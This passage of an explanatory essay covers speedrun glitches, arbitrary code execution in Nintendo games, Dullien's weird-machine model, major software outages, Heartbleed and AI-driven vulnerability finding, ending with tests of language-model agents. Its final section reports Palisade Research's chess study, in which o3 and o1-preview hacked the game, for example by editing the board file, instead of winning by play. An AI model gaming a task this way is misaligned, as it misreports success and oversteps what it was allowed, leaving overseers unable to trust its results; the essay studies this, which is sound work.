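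Physical trials also need supervision and can cause damage. Kadian and colleagues' 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, while the same tests in simulation took less than a minute. Safety rules required a person to watch the robot and end any run after 40 collisions to protect it. Thompson's chip was more like a program than a robot in these respects. The search ran for two to three weeks without human attention, a signal reset the chip before each trial, and no arrangement of its units could damage it.

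Using more machines speeds up a search only if the machines are alike in the ways that affect the result. A thousand robots that each complete one trial a minute would finish a million trials in about 17 hours. A discovery like the Roomba's would work on all of them, since every robot of that model lacks rear bumpers. But Whitley and colleagues could not split their search among several chips of the same model, because a circuit that works on one chip may fail on another.

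### Whether physical glitches are rare or undiscovered

People may have found fewer glitches in physical environments than in software because they have run fewer physical trials. If n random trials turn up no exploit, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 5,500 trials, that limit is about one in 1,800. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million trials. The fast simulator could run these in five minutes, but a robot running one trial a minute would need nearly six years. The lack of reported glitches in ordinary robots is therefore weak evidence that such glitches are rare.

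The evolved circuits support this explanation. Thompson's search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, or about 250,000 trials, and found a solution that relied on physical effects that engineers try to exclude. Rowhammer is also a physical fault, and programs can test for it at the speed of software.

However, these cases all involve electronics that amplify small differences, as well as trials that are easy to repeat. A transistor can turn a small voltage difference into a large one, and memory can turn a small loss of charge into a wrong bit. Ordinary objects such as cups and floors seldom amplify small differences. The cases therefore fit equally well with the view that glitches are common in electronics and rare elsewhere. An automated rig that threw balls or pushed blocks a million times, searching for high scores, could help separate the two explanations. If it found many isolated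 peaks, the number of trials would be the better explanation.

After the same number of trials, the real robot's map of gaits had fewer peaks than the simulator's, which is evidence against the rival explanation. The test was small, but none of the other experiments held the number of trials equal.

Even if physical glitches were common, most would probably be worth less than software glitches. Someone who finds a glitch in a program can usually use it on every identical copy, as long as the settings and inputs are the same. A physical glitch may stop working when the temperature changes or someone unplugs a nearby soldering iron. Suppose a trick earns 1 unit of reward per machine. If it works on a million copies of a program, it earns a million units, but if it depends on the quirks of a single chip, it earns one. There are exceptions, such as the Roomba's missing bumpers, which are part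 of a design that many machines share.

Fewer trials probably explain much of the shortage of recorded physical glitches, but not why those glitches are harder to repeat and copy. Physical trials may also become easier to run in large numbers. A company with a million robots, each attempting one task a minute, would collect a million trials a minute, and its robots could share any trick that worked on all of them.

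## Speedrun glitches and how one fault gives control of a program

Video game players already pool their trials, as a million connected robots might. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible. They post videos of their runs as proof and share the tricks they find, so everyone with the same version of the game can soon use one player's discovery. The earliest listed record for Super Mario Bros., a 1985 game, dates from April 1999, so players have searched publicly for shortcuts for more than 25 years.

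Most games have several speedrun categories. The "any%" category allows almost any trick that reaches the ending, while others ban certain glitches or require the player to collect a certain number of items. Players can't edit the game, so they can use only glitches that a sequence of button presses can trigger.

### Three glitches in Super Mario 64

The most famous glitch in Super Mario 64, a game from 1996, comes from a missing check. When Mario does a long jump, the game multiplies his speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48. Backward speed is negative, so the cap never limits it. This rarely matters on flat ground, because Mario slows down before he can jump again. On stairs he lands almost immediately, so the player can jump again before he slows down. TASVideos, a site that publishes speedruns made with special software, describes several ways to repeat the jump on one staircase.

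If Mario starts at a speed of −16 and loses no speed between jumps, he reaches about −923 after ten jumps, 19 times the forward limit. The game checks for collisions only four times per frame, so at that speed he can pass through a thin barrier. Every extra jump adds speed, so a player who stumbled on the glitch could improve it step by step. Nintendo removed the glitch from a later Japanese version.

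Another glitch comes from a position number that wraps around. The game stores Mario's position as a number with a fractional part, but the code that looks for the floor beneath him converts it to a 16-bit whole number, which can only range from −32,768 to 32,767. Larger values start again from the bottom of that range, so a position of 65,636 becomes 100. If Mario travels 65,536 units sideways, the game finds the floor he started on, although the screen shows nothing there. Players call these invisible copies of the level parallel universes.

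Reaching one takes a speed of about 262,144. The game moves Mario in four steps per frame and stops him if a step ends where it finds no floor, so each step has to cover about 65,536 units. At a speed of 150,000, the first step would end outside the level and the game would stop him. Twenty-four perfect backward jumps, again starting from a speed of −16, would be enough to reach the required speed.

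Nobody has managed to repeat the most famous upward jump in Super Mario 64. On 21 September 2013, DOTA_Teabag was racing an opponent when Mario suddenly shot up through the platform above him. In 2015 another player, pannenkoek2012, offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce the jump in an emulator, a program that imitates a console. He also changed a single bit of Mario's height and got a very similar jump. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) gives the stored values as C5837800 before the change and C4837800 after it, which represent heights of −4,207 and −1,051.75. The bit is part of the number's exponent, so flipping it divided the height by four.

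Many articles and videos have since blamed a cosmic ray. LunaticJ (2024), in *The Biggest Myth in Speedrunning History*, traces this story to a 2020 article that treated both the flipped bit and the cosmic ray as confirmed, when neither was. DOTA_Teabag's cartridge was in poor condition, and he often had to tilt it to start the game. Another player bought the console and cartridge to test them but could not reproduce the jump. LunaticJ considers a hardware fault much more likely than a cosmic ray. A contributor to the TASVideos forum wrote that no sequence of inputs alone could have flipped the bit. In *Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip*, a member of the SystemSafety mailing list called the cosmic ray an assumption that went well beyond the evidence. A flipped bit fits the video well, but it may not have happened, and if it did, its cause is unknown.

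A flipped bit can change Mario's height by an amount that is not a power of two, because the game does not store his height as a whole number. The flip that pannenkoek2012 tested moved him by 3,155.25 units. LunaticJ also argues that a flip could not explain another player's sudden drop of about 900 units in 2022, but that argument assumes a flip always changes a number by a power of two, as it does with whole numbers.

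Whatever caused it, the jump is useless to speedrunners, because they know of no action that brings it about.

### Record times and the Fosbury flop

Super Mario 64 normally requires 70 stars to reach the final level. According to TASVideos, discoveries cut this to 31, 16, 1 and finally 0. In late 2024, The Gold Split, a weekly speedrunning newsletter, listed the records as 6 minutes 17 seconds with no stars and 46 minutes 26 seconds with 70. The 70-star category bans the major skips but allows some smaller glitches.

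The gap is even larger in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a 1998 adventure game. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda* lists a run of 3 minutes 51 seconds from May 2023. Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Speed Runner Beats Game* reports a glitchless record of 3 hours 39 minutes. The glitchless record is old, so the ratio today is probably somewhat smaller.

| Game | Fastest with glitches | Fastest without the major glitches | Ratio |
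|---|---|---|---|
| Ocarina of Time | 3 min 51 s | 3 h 39 min | 57 |
| Super Mario 64 | 6 min 17 s | 46 min 26 s | 7.4 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 4 min 54.3 s | 5 min 2.7 s | 1.03 |

A long search for glitches doesn't always uncover a huge shortcut. More than 2,000 players have worked on Super Mario Bros. over decades, yet its glitches save only about eight seconds. Niftski's any% record, set on 31 October 2026, was two frames (about a thirtieth of a second) short of perfect, according to Velasco (2026) in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*.

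The Ocarina of Time speedrun record fell in sudden steps. Kotaku Australia reports that players spent four years trying to get below 17 minutes before one managed 16:58. Another player then used a newly discovered way to jump straight to the credits, and soon cut the record by about four minutes, to 12:59.

The nearest equivalent in a physical sport is probably the Fosbury flop. Most leading high jumpers in the 1960s used the straddle, rolling over the bar face down. Dick Fosbury went over backwards and won the 1968 Olympic title. Arching his back let his body clear the bar while his centre of mass passed close to it or below it, so he could clear a greater height with the same effort. But the first flop jumper to hold the world record, in 1973, raised it only from 2.29 metres to 2.30. A straddle jumper took the record back later in the decade. By 1993 flop jumpers had raised it to 2.45 metres,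 a gain of 7%, some of which presumably came from better training.

Fosbury also reached his technique gradually, by leaning further and further back in an older style of jump. The technique couldn't add to the energy his legs supplied.

However, this comparison makes physical sport look less open to shortcuts than it is, because officials ban the biggest ones. In the 1904 Olympic marathon, Fred Lorz covered part of the course by car and crossed the line first, but the organisers disqualified him. In 1956, Spanish javelin throwers began spinning like discus throwers. One of them reportedly threw 112 metres when the official record was below 86, and the sport's governing body banned the technique.

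When speedrunners keep the same rules and route, their records also improve slowly. GamesRadar+ reports that in July 2026 the 16-star record for *Super Mario 64* fell from 14:35 to 14:32, an improvement of about 0.3% and the first in over three years. The remaining difference is that a program can let a player skip almost the whole course using only the ordinary controls.

### Turning button presses into instructions

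The fastest runs of Ocarina of Time use arbitrary code execution, which means making a running program carry out instructions the player chooses. This is possible because a console stores everything as numbers, including the game's instructions, the positions of its characters and the state of the controller. If the processor reaches the wrong part of memory, it treats the numbers there as instructions.

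TASVideos explains how one such run works. Link is the character the player controls.

1. The player collects certain gems and walks back and forth between two areas. This changes which objects the game loads and where in memory it puts them.
2. Link picks up a rock, and the player gets the camera far enough away that the rock stops updating. When Link then walks into the next area, the game deletes the rock but keeps a note of where it was in memory. It goes on writing the rock's position and angle there.
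3. The game loads part of its own code into the space that the rock used to occupy. Link drops the missing rock at a particular angle, and the number for that angle overwrites part of an instruction.
4. The damaged instruction sends the processor to a place that holds two numbers, the direction Link last moved in and the direction he last targeted. The player has already set these so that together they form a valid instruction, which means "jump to the controller data".
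5. For six frames, the buttons and stick positions on two controllers serve as the program. They tell the game to play the closing credits.

In the first of those frames, the player holds down five buttons and pushes the stick to a particular position. The console stores this combination as 241CF0F0, which its processor reads as an instruction to put a certain number into temporary storage.

The game divides a full turn into 65,536 possible angles. The rock's angle has to be one of 44 of these, a range of about a quarter of a degree, and the two directions have to be exactly right. If only that pair of directions works, choosing all three angles at random would succeed about once in 6.4 trillion attempts. Most near misses presumably crash the game or do nothing useful. By the payoff definition, this is a much clearer isolated peak than the Q*bert bug.

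Nobody can aim a joystick to a 65,536th of a turn, but players can still hit an exact angle reliably because some of Link's moves turn him by a fixed amount. A memorised series of moves from a fixed starting point produces the same angle every time. The game discards small errors in the player's hand movements, just as Turing's discrete-state machines discard small disturbances.

Players also reach the credits early in Super Mario World (1990). In *Submission #6432* by Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), Mario grabs a coin just as his dinosaur, Yoshi, starts to eat it. This leaves an empty entry on Yoshi's tongue, and an enemy that appears at that moment fills it. The designers never meant Yoshi to eat this enemy, so the game has no proper code for what happens next and jumps to an address with no memory attached. The processor then reads whatever value last passed along its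 wires.

The processor runs these leftover values as instructions. Some depend on Yoshi's position and on the buttons the player is holding. The processor runs through hundreds of meaningless commands until it reaches the controller data, where three frames of button presses start the credits. One leftover value happens to switch off the interruptions that would otherwise send the processor back, which Doomsday31415 and colleagues call a miracle.

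Human players can use the same kind of trick without special software. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* reports that the player SethBling first did so in 2015, in 5 minutes 59 seconds. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) describes how he did it in under 55 seconds in 2018, with certain buttons held down on four controllers. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)* lists a 41-second run from June 2020.

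### Dullien's weird machines

Security researchers use the concept of a "weird machine" to explain in general why a single fault can give so much control. The term comes from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*. People used it loosely for years before Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defined it exactly.

Dullien starts with the machine the programmer wants, which has a finite number of states and moves between them in response to inputs. He calls this the intended finite-state machine, and by definition it has no bugs. But the programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes that computer imitate the intended machine.

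The computer has vastly more states than the intended machine. Dullien's model computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, so its memory alone can be in 2²·⁰⁹⁷·¹⁵² (2 to the power of 2,097,152) different states. He sorts the computer's states into three groups:

- Sane states represent a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur partway through an intended step and always lead to a sane state.
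- Weird states are all the rest, and they have no intended meaning.

A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program usually can't detect this, so it keeps responding to inputs as before. Its ordinary steps now turn one weird state into another, and each input acts as an instruction that selects the next step. This accidental computer is called the weird machine. An exploit is a series of inputs that programs the weird machine to break one of the intended machine's security rules.

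Dullien divides exploitation into setup, entry into a weird state, and programming. In the Ocarina of Time run, the walking back and forth is setup, and the deleted rock in Link's hands takes the game into a weird state. The player then programs the weird machine by turning Link and dropping the rock. Weird machines are awkward to program because nobody designed them to be programmed. Dullien suggests that attackers like to take control of the processor's next instruction because it lets them switch to a clearly documented machine. The player does this by redirecting the processor to the controllers.

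### Two versions of a secret-keeping program

Dullien shows how much a program's details matter by writing the same program in two ways. The intended machine stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone submits a stored password, the machine returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes n attempts should have at most about an n in 4.3 billion chance of getting someone else's secret.

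One version keeps the pairs in a flat array, a fixed row of memory cells, and searches the row from the beginning each time. The other uses a linked list, in which each entry has a third cell with the address of the next entry, so the program doesn't have to search through thousands of empty cells.

The attacker may send inputs and may flip one bit of memory, once, at any moment. The bit can be anywhere except in the few cells that the program uses for its current calculation.

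*Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) describes how an attacker can beat the linked list with nine inputs and one flipped bit. The attacker first stores and withdraws a few pairs until one of its own entries occupies cells 6 to 8, just before the defender's entry. It then flips one bit in the link to its own entry, changing the link from 6 to 7, so the program reads that entry as starting one cell later.

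| Cell | What it holds | How the program reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Not part of the entry |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Link to another entry | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Link to another entry |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Not part of the entry |

The attacker submits its own secret as a password. The program finds a match in cell 7, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes what it treats as the entry. When it deletes an entry, the program writes the address of the next free space, 12, into the entry's link cell. That link cell is now cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the program replaces the password with 12. The attacker then submits 12 and receives the defender's secret.

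This attack uses only instructions that the programmer wrote, run in an order that the program's code allows. A defence that only stops attackers from redirecting the processor would therefore not prevent it.

Dullien works through everything that one flipped bit could do to the flat array and proves that the same attacker gains almost nothing. If the flip changes the defender's password, the attacker knows neither the old password nor the new one. If it changes a secret, the attacker still needs the password. If it puts a password into an empty pair, the program may print a zero, and then the pair is empty again. If it puts a secret into an empty pair, the program ignores the pair until overwriting it. A flip can also give two pairs the same password or turn part of a pair into zero, which is just as harmless.

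The proof then shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same information with at most 10,000 extra inputs, including those needed to fill up to 4,999 spaces with dummy pairs and empty them again. Flipping bits therefore helps the attacker at most as much as about 10,000 extra guesses would, which raises the chance of success by roughly 2 in a million, whereas the attack on the linked list always works.

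In the array, a flipped bit alters the contents of only one pair. In the list, it can alter an address, which changes the meaning of every cell the program reads from there. The list therefore has no limit on the effect of a flipped bit, whereas the array has one somewhat like the limit a Lipschitz constant puts on how fast a function can change.

Dullien's result is encouraging for designers, but it covers only a tiny program and an attacker who can flip only one bit. He warns that it is extremely hard to show that a complex program is safe in this sense, and that experts have often dismissed faults as harmless that someone later exploited. Even a program without bugs may still be unsafe when hardware fails, as with the linked list, which works correctly until the bit flips.

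### Why physical faults seldom become general-purpose tools

A processor can carry out any computation that fits in its memory, so a fault that gives someone control of its instructions lets them run any of those computations. A worn lock may open with the wrong key, but its few parts can make only a few movements, and the fault doesn't add many more. Nobody can use that fault to make the lock open other doors or forge a signature.

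Errors also build up in most physical mechanisms. If a physical exploit took 300 steps and each step worked 99% of the time, the whole sequence would work in about 5% of attempts. The Super Mario World glitch runs hundreds of unintended instructions, but the console carries out each one exactly, so the sequence works whenever the starting conditions are right.

Rowhammer is a physical fault that can become a general-purpose tool, but only because it occurs inside a computer. Living cells are probably the best exception outside electronics. They build proteins by following genetic instructions, and they can't always distinguish a virus's instructions from their own. A virus therefore needs little machinery of its own, because the cell will make copies of it. Unlike locks, bridges and billiard tables, cells and computers store exact instructions and have general machinery for carrying them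 out.

Software is also more like a lock when the physical details of the hardware matter. Doomsday31415 and colleagues wrote button sequences that started the credits in two frames instead of three. The sequences worked in an emulator, but none worked on a real console.

### How players find glitches

Players often find the first clue by accident. In October 2019, according to TASVideos, a player noticed that if Link changed rooms while his boomerang was holding an object, the object turned into a door. Players had seen similar oddities as early as 2007 but could not explain them. By 2019 they had much better tools for inspecting the game's memory, and worked out that the game was still writing to the memory where the object had been. Within two weeks they could change the contents of treasure chests. Two weeks after that they achieved arbitrary code execution, and a month later they had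 full control of the game.

Many players also make tool-assisted speedruns, in which they use an emulator to choose the inputs for every frame. They can pause the game, read its memory, save its exact state and return to that state after a mistake. Exact replay gives a learning program the same advantage. The Ocarina of Time run lasted 6 minutes 37 seconds and took about 20,000 returns to saved states.

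Some searches are more systematic. The makers of that run used simulation tools to look for another way to arrange the memory, one that didn't require collecting two of the gems. They found none, even after considering two other versions of the game. Their method depends on the first Japanese version, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip, but it works on every copy of that version.

Players also keep detailed shared notes. Ukikipedia's *RTA Guide*, part of a community encyclopedia about Super Mario 64, directs newcomers to a spreadsheet with the best known method for each star. Such notes let players combine tricks that different people found years apart.

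The remake of *Ocarina of Time* showed how quickly speedrunners now find glitches. *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) described players making Link jump far higher than he should. A day later, *Inject Ocarina Of Time Remake Speedruns Straight Into My Veins* (Grayson, 2026) quoted a player who had found a way to finish one of the later dungeons as a child, which automatically turns Link into an adult. By 27 November, Nintendo had released an update that removed endless jumping, hovering and a trick for warping to the wrong place (Gaming Reinvented, *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech*, 2026).

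Other glitches take much longer to find. In Super Mario 64, players tried for 20 years to open a door at the bottom of a moat while it was underwater. In an old conversation quoted by TASVideos, one expert called this impossible, but players managed it in 2016. Even a long, determined, failed search is therefore weak evidence that a glitch doesn't exist.

People found all of these speedrun glitches. An AI agent discovered the Q*bert bug using only the screen and its score, but the same method would probably fail to find the Ocarina of Time glitch. Collecting extra gems and walking back and forth would seem like wasted time to an agent rewarded for finishing quickly, because these steps save time only once the whole sequence is complete. The players could work towards the glitch because they could read the game's memory and see that each step had put another number in the right place.

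## Failures and vulnerabilities in deployed software and networks

When a speedrunner's glitch goes wrong, one console freezes. Many connected machines at airlines, hospitals and banks run the same software, so one small mistake can stop millions of them. The companies responsible often publish reports that trace these failures step by step.

### Faults that waited for the right input

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of attack-detection rule that the company had introduced in February. Each rule of this type had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values to compare with them.

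For five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the two rules sent out on 19 July had a specific requirement in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Because it ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

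CrowdStrike had tested the rules, but all 12 of its automated test cases also had a wildcard in the 21st field, so changing the other 20 fields would not have revealed the fault. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it was designed on the assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

An outage at Google on 12 June 2025 also began with a fault that tests had never triggered. Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), describes a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services against usage limits and other policies. On 29 May, Google added a new check and released it one region at a time to catch problems early. But the new code ran only when a policy required it, and none did during the release.

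Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so the program crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Gmail and dozens of other products had problems. Google's status page ran on the same infrastructure, so the company took about an hour to post its first public notice. Google had released the code gradually, but this gave no protection because the data that triggered the fault spread everywhere almost at once.

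Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, had an outage in November 2025 when a file exceeded a size limit (Cloudflare, 2025). Its software uses this file of "features" to recognise automated visitors. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file past 200. The software stopped with an error, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. A file with 199 features would have worked normally, so the limit was a cliff like the one in the knapsack problem.

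### An empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had an outage in October 2025 that depended on timing. Computers find a service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. At AWS, one program regularly writes new plans for these addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the following sequence for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on:

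1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old plans.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.
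5. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could repair it.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. There were so many that its attempts to reconnect expired before it could finish, and it queued them again. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by restarting parts of the system. Then a backlog of network settings left some new machines without connections. These machines failed automatic health checks, which then removed working equipment from service.

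The fault in the Enactors was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two programs acted first. An outsider could not have triggered it reliably, as speedrunners do with glitches, because they could not choose the delay, and the same requests on another day would almost certainly have done nothing.

### Recovery after the repair

In all four of these outages, problems continued for hours or days after engineers had withdrawn or repaired the original fault.

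| Outage | Time to withdraw or repair the original fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of computers within 11 days |
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | About 7.5 hours for the last product |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Just under 6 hours |

Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure was slow because the company's software loads early whenever Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could receive a correction. People had to repair them by hand. In some of Google's larger regions, thousands of restarting programs queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

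Overload played a larger part in a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), a code change in July had introduced a bug that made processes compete for a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because the test servers had fewer processor cores than the production servers, so fewer processes competed.

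The bug caused no trouble until three things happened together. Nearly 14% of the servers that connect users to Microsoft's email service were out of use, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the remaining servers, and usage in North America reached its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes even this combination as within normal operating limits.

A simplified example shows how a little extra traffic can have a large effect. Suppose a service has 100 servers, each of which freezes if it receives more than 100 requests a second. With 14 out of use, the other 86 can handle 8,600 requests a second. At 8,500, each server receives about 99 and none freezes. At 8,700, each receives about 101, which is over the limit. When one freezes, the other 85 receive about 102 each, and every further failure makes the next more likely.

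In the real outage, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Users' phones and computers kept trying to connect, with attempts up to 68% above normal, and this traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the overload sustains itself after its original cause has gone. Infoblox estimates from traffic data that the outage lasted almost 18 hours. Microsoft counted nearly 24 hours of disruption in its final report, summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, though the severity varied by region and over time.

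In these outages, undoing the original mistake did not immediately restore normal service, whereas someone who throws a ball too hard can throw the next one more gently.

### What networks add

A mechanical fault usually damages things near it, but distance gives little protection on a computer network. Infoblox found that Microsoft's email traffic collapsed first in Chicago and Santiago, more than 8,000 kilometres apart, and then around the world within about 20 minutes. During the AWS outage, some customers of its data service Redshift could not run queries in any region, because one step relied on a system in Virginia.

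On 13 November 2026, the day after the Microsoft outage began, excess data traffic disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control air traffic between US airports. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the traffic came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. The Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for almost five hours. The roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air all landed safely. A contractor had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site, but investigators had not established the root cause when the statement came out.

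Spare machines also help less when they are identical copies. If three machines each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a million. But a fault that stops one will stop all three if they run the same program on the same input. AWS ran three independent Enactors so that the service would survive if one failed, but the race condition could occur only when at least two were running.

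Cloudflare's outage shows how some variety in software can limit the damage from a fault. The company was running two versions of its software while it replaced the old one. The oversized file made the new version return error pages. The old version kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many real people. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores saw no effect.

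At Microsoft, each failed server put more load on the others, so the failure spread from server to server. CrowdStrike's update sent the same file to every machine, and each crashed independently of the others. Physical products can also share a design defect, but wear and use differ, so cars with the same weak bolt break down at different times.

### The Iberian blackout

Electricity grids can fail in a cascade too. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in less than a minute. In its factual report that October, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that a chain of excessive voltages had caused the blackout. The panel had not seen a European blackout with this cause before.

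Generators have protective devices that disconnect them if the voltage gets too high. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost about 355 megawatts of generation when Spain was using roughly 25,000. Some of the lost generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed about three seconds later. Portugal took about 12 hours to restore its transmission grid, and Spain took about 16.

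In both the blackout and the Microsoft outage, equipment dropped out at a threshold, and each loss pushed the remaining equipment closer to its own threshold. Both failures spread faster than people could respond, and operators had to restore service in stages to avoid another collapse. Cascades like these do not require software, so they are weak evidence for a difference between software and physical environments.

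But the grid's operators had some warning. They noticed unusual oscillations twice in the half hour before the blackout and acted to dampen them, whereas CrowdStrike's rules worked perfectly until one caused a crash. The blackout was also contained when the lines to France disconnected, so almost all of the rest of Europe kept its power. Microsoft had partitioned its network to contain failures, but the partitions did not stop the cascade.

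### A missing length check

These outages benefited nobody, and most were useless even to an attacker. CrowdStrike's program read memory it should not have, but the company and an outside reviewer confirmed that an attacker could not exploit the bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

Heartbleed was a very similar mistake, and attackers could gain a lot by exploiting it. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. One feature lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending a short message, which the other computer sends back. The message includes a number giving its length. OpenSSL did not check this number against the actual length, so if the number was too large, the reply also contained whatever came next in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time.

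The server memory exposed by the Heartbleed bug could contain passwords or the secret key that proves a website's identity. The bug was in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before its disclosure in April 2014. The internet services company Netcraft estimated at the time that it affected about half a million trusted websites. The fix mainly added a check that compared a message's claimed length with its actual length.

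Many different overstated lengths triggered Heartbleed, and larger overstatements produced longer replies, so the flaw was not strictly an isolated payoff peak. It stayed hidden, despite being easy to trigger, because the affected computer usually did not crash. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could therefore trigger the flaw without detecting it.

### How many flaws people and AI systems find

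Most publicly reported vulnerabilities receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, up from about 40,000 in 2024. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and added 245 to it in 2025. The security company VulnCheck uses broader criteria and counted 884. These counts equal about 0.5% and 1.8% of the year's new CVE entries, though some of the exploited flaws were older. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because victims don't detect or report every attack.

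A typical reported flaw seems to be of little use to attackers in practice. Some flaws give an attacker too little, and others affect software that few people use. In other cases, attackers may have lacked the time or skill to build an exploit, and AI systems could change that.

The US defence research agency DARPA ended a two-year competition for automated systems that find and repair software flaws in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

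Language models improved quickly after that. Mozilla reported in April 2026 that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 for a version released two months before. Anthropic also tested whether the two models could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These results date from the spring, so they probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

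A model that reads source code can find an unchecked length and work out which input would exploit it, instead of searching blindly. Someone reading the 64-bit program could likewise see its special value.

The rush to repair such flaws may also cause outages. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that institutions are hurrying to update their software because AI models find vulnerabilities so fast, and that experts expect some of this work to go wrong. But Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the November outages were ordinary cascading failures and had nothing to do with AI writing code.

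### Changes that nobody reports

Companies investigate small changes that cause disasters but seldom write about harmless ones. AWS has published roughly one major incident summary a year since 2019, although DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that its software updates frequently. Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and called the November failure its worst outage since 2019.

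A cluster of failures can make major outages seem unusually frequent when they are not. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November 2026, the most in a year. But there were only three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, fewer than the typical five.

Vulnerability counts have a similar bias, because they depend on how many people and AI systems are looking and which programs they examine. Mozilla's jump from 22 to 271 in two months does not mean that Firefox became 12 times less secure. To estimate how often small changes matter, researchers also need to count the harmless ones, as they did in the experiments with random edits and flipped bits.

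Even in those experiments, researchers can classify a harmful change as harmless if they stop too soon. CrowdStrike's missing value was present for five months before it caused an outage, Google's new check for two weeks, and Microsoft's bug for more than three months.

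## Tests of language-model agents in software tasks

An agent that learns only from a score cannot learn that its designers wanted it to play the game normally. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing about games, programming and cheating, so it could in principle recognise a glitch and avoid using it. The phantom crafting and NetHack cases suggest that human knowledge gives limited protection against glitch-seeking, but neither of those agents could state what its designers wanted.

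Researchers now test language models by giving them tasks on a computer, where they can read files and run commands. They usually say a model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Only some of this cheating uses glitches.

### A chess game the models could not win

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the August 2025 version of the study. OpenAI's o3 never won by playing chess, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models that did not reason at length before acting, hacked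 the game only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

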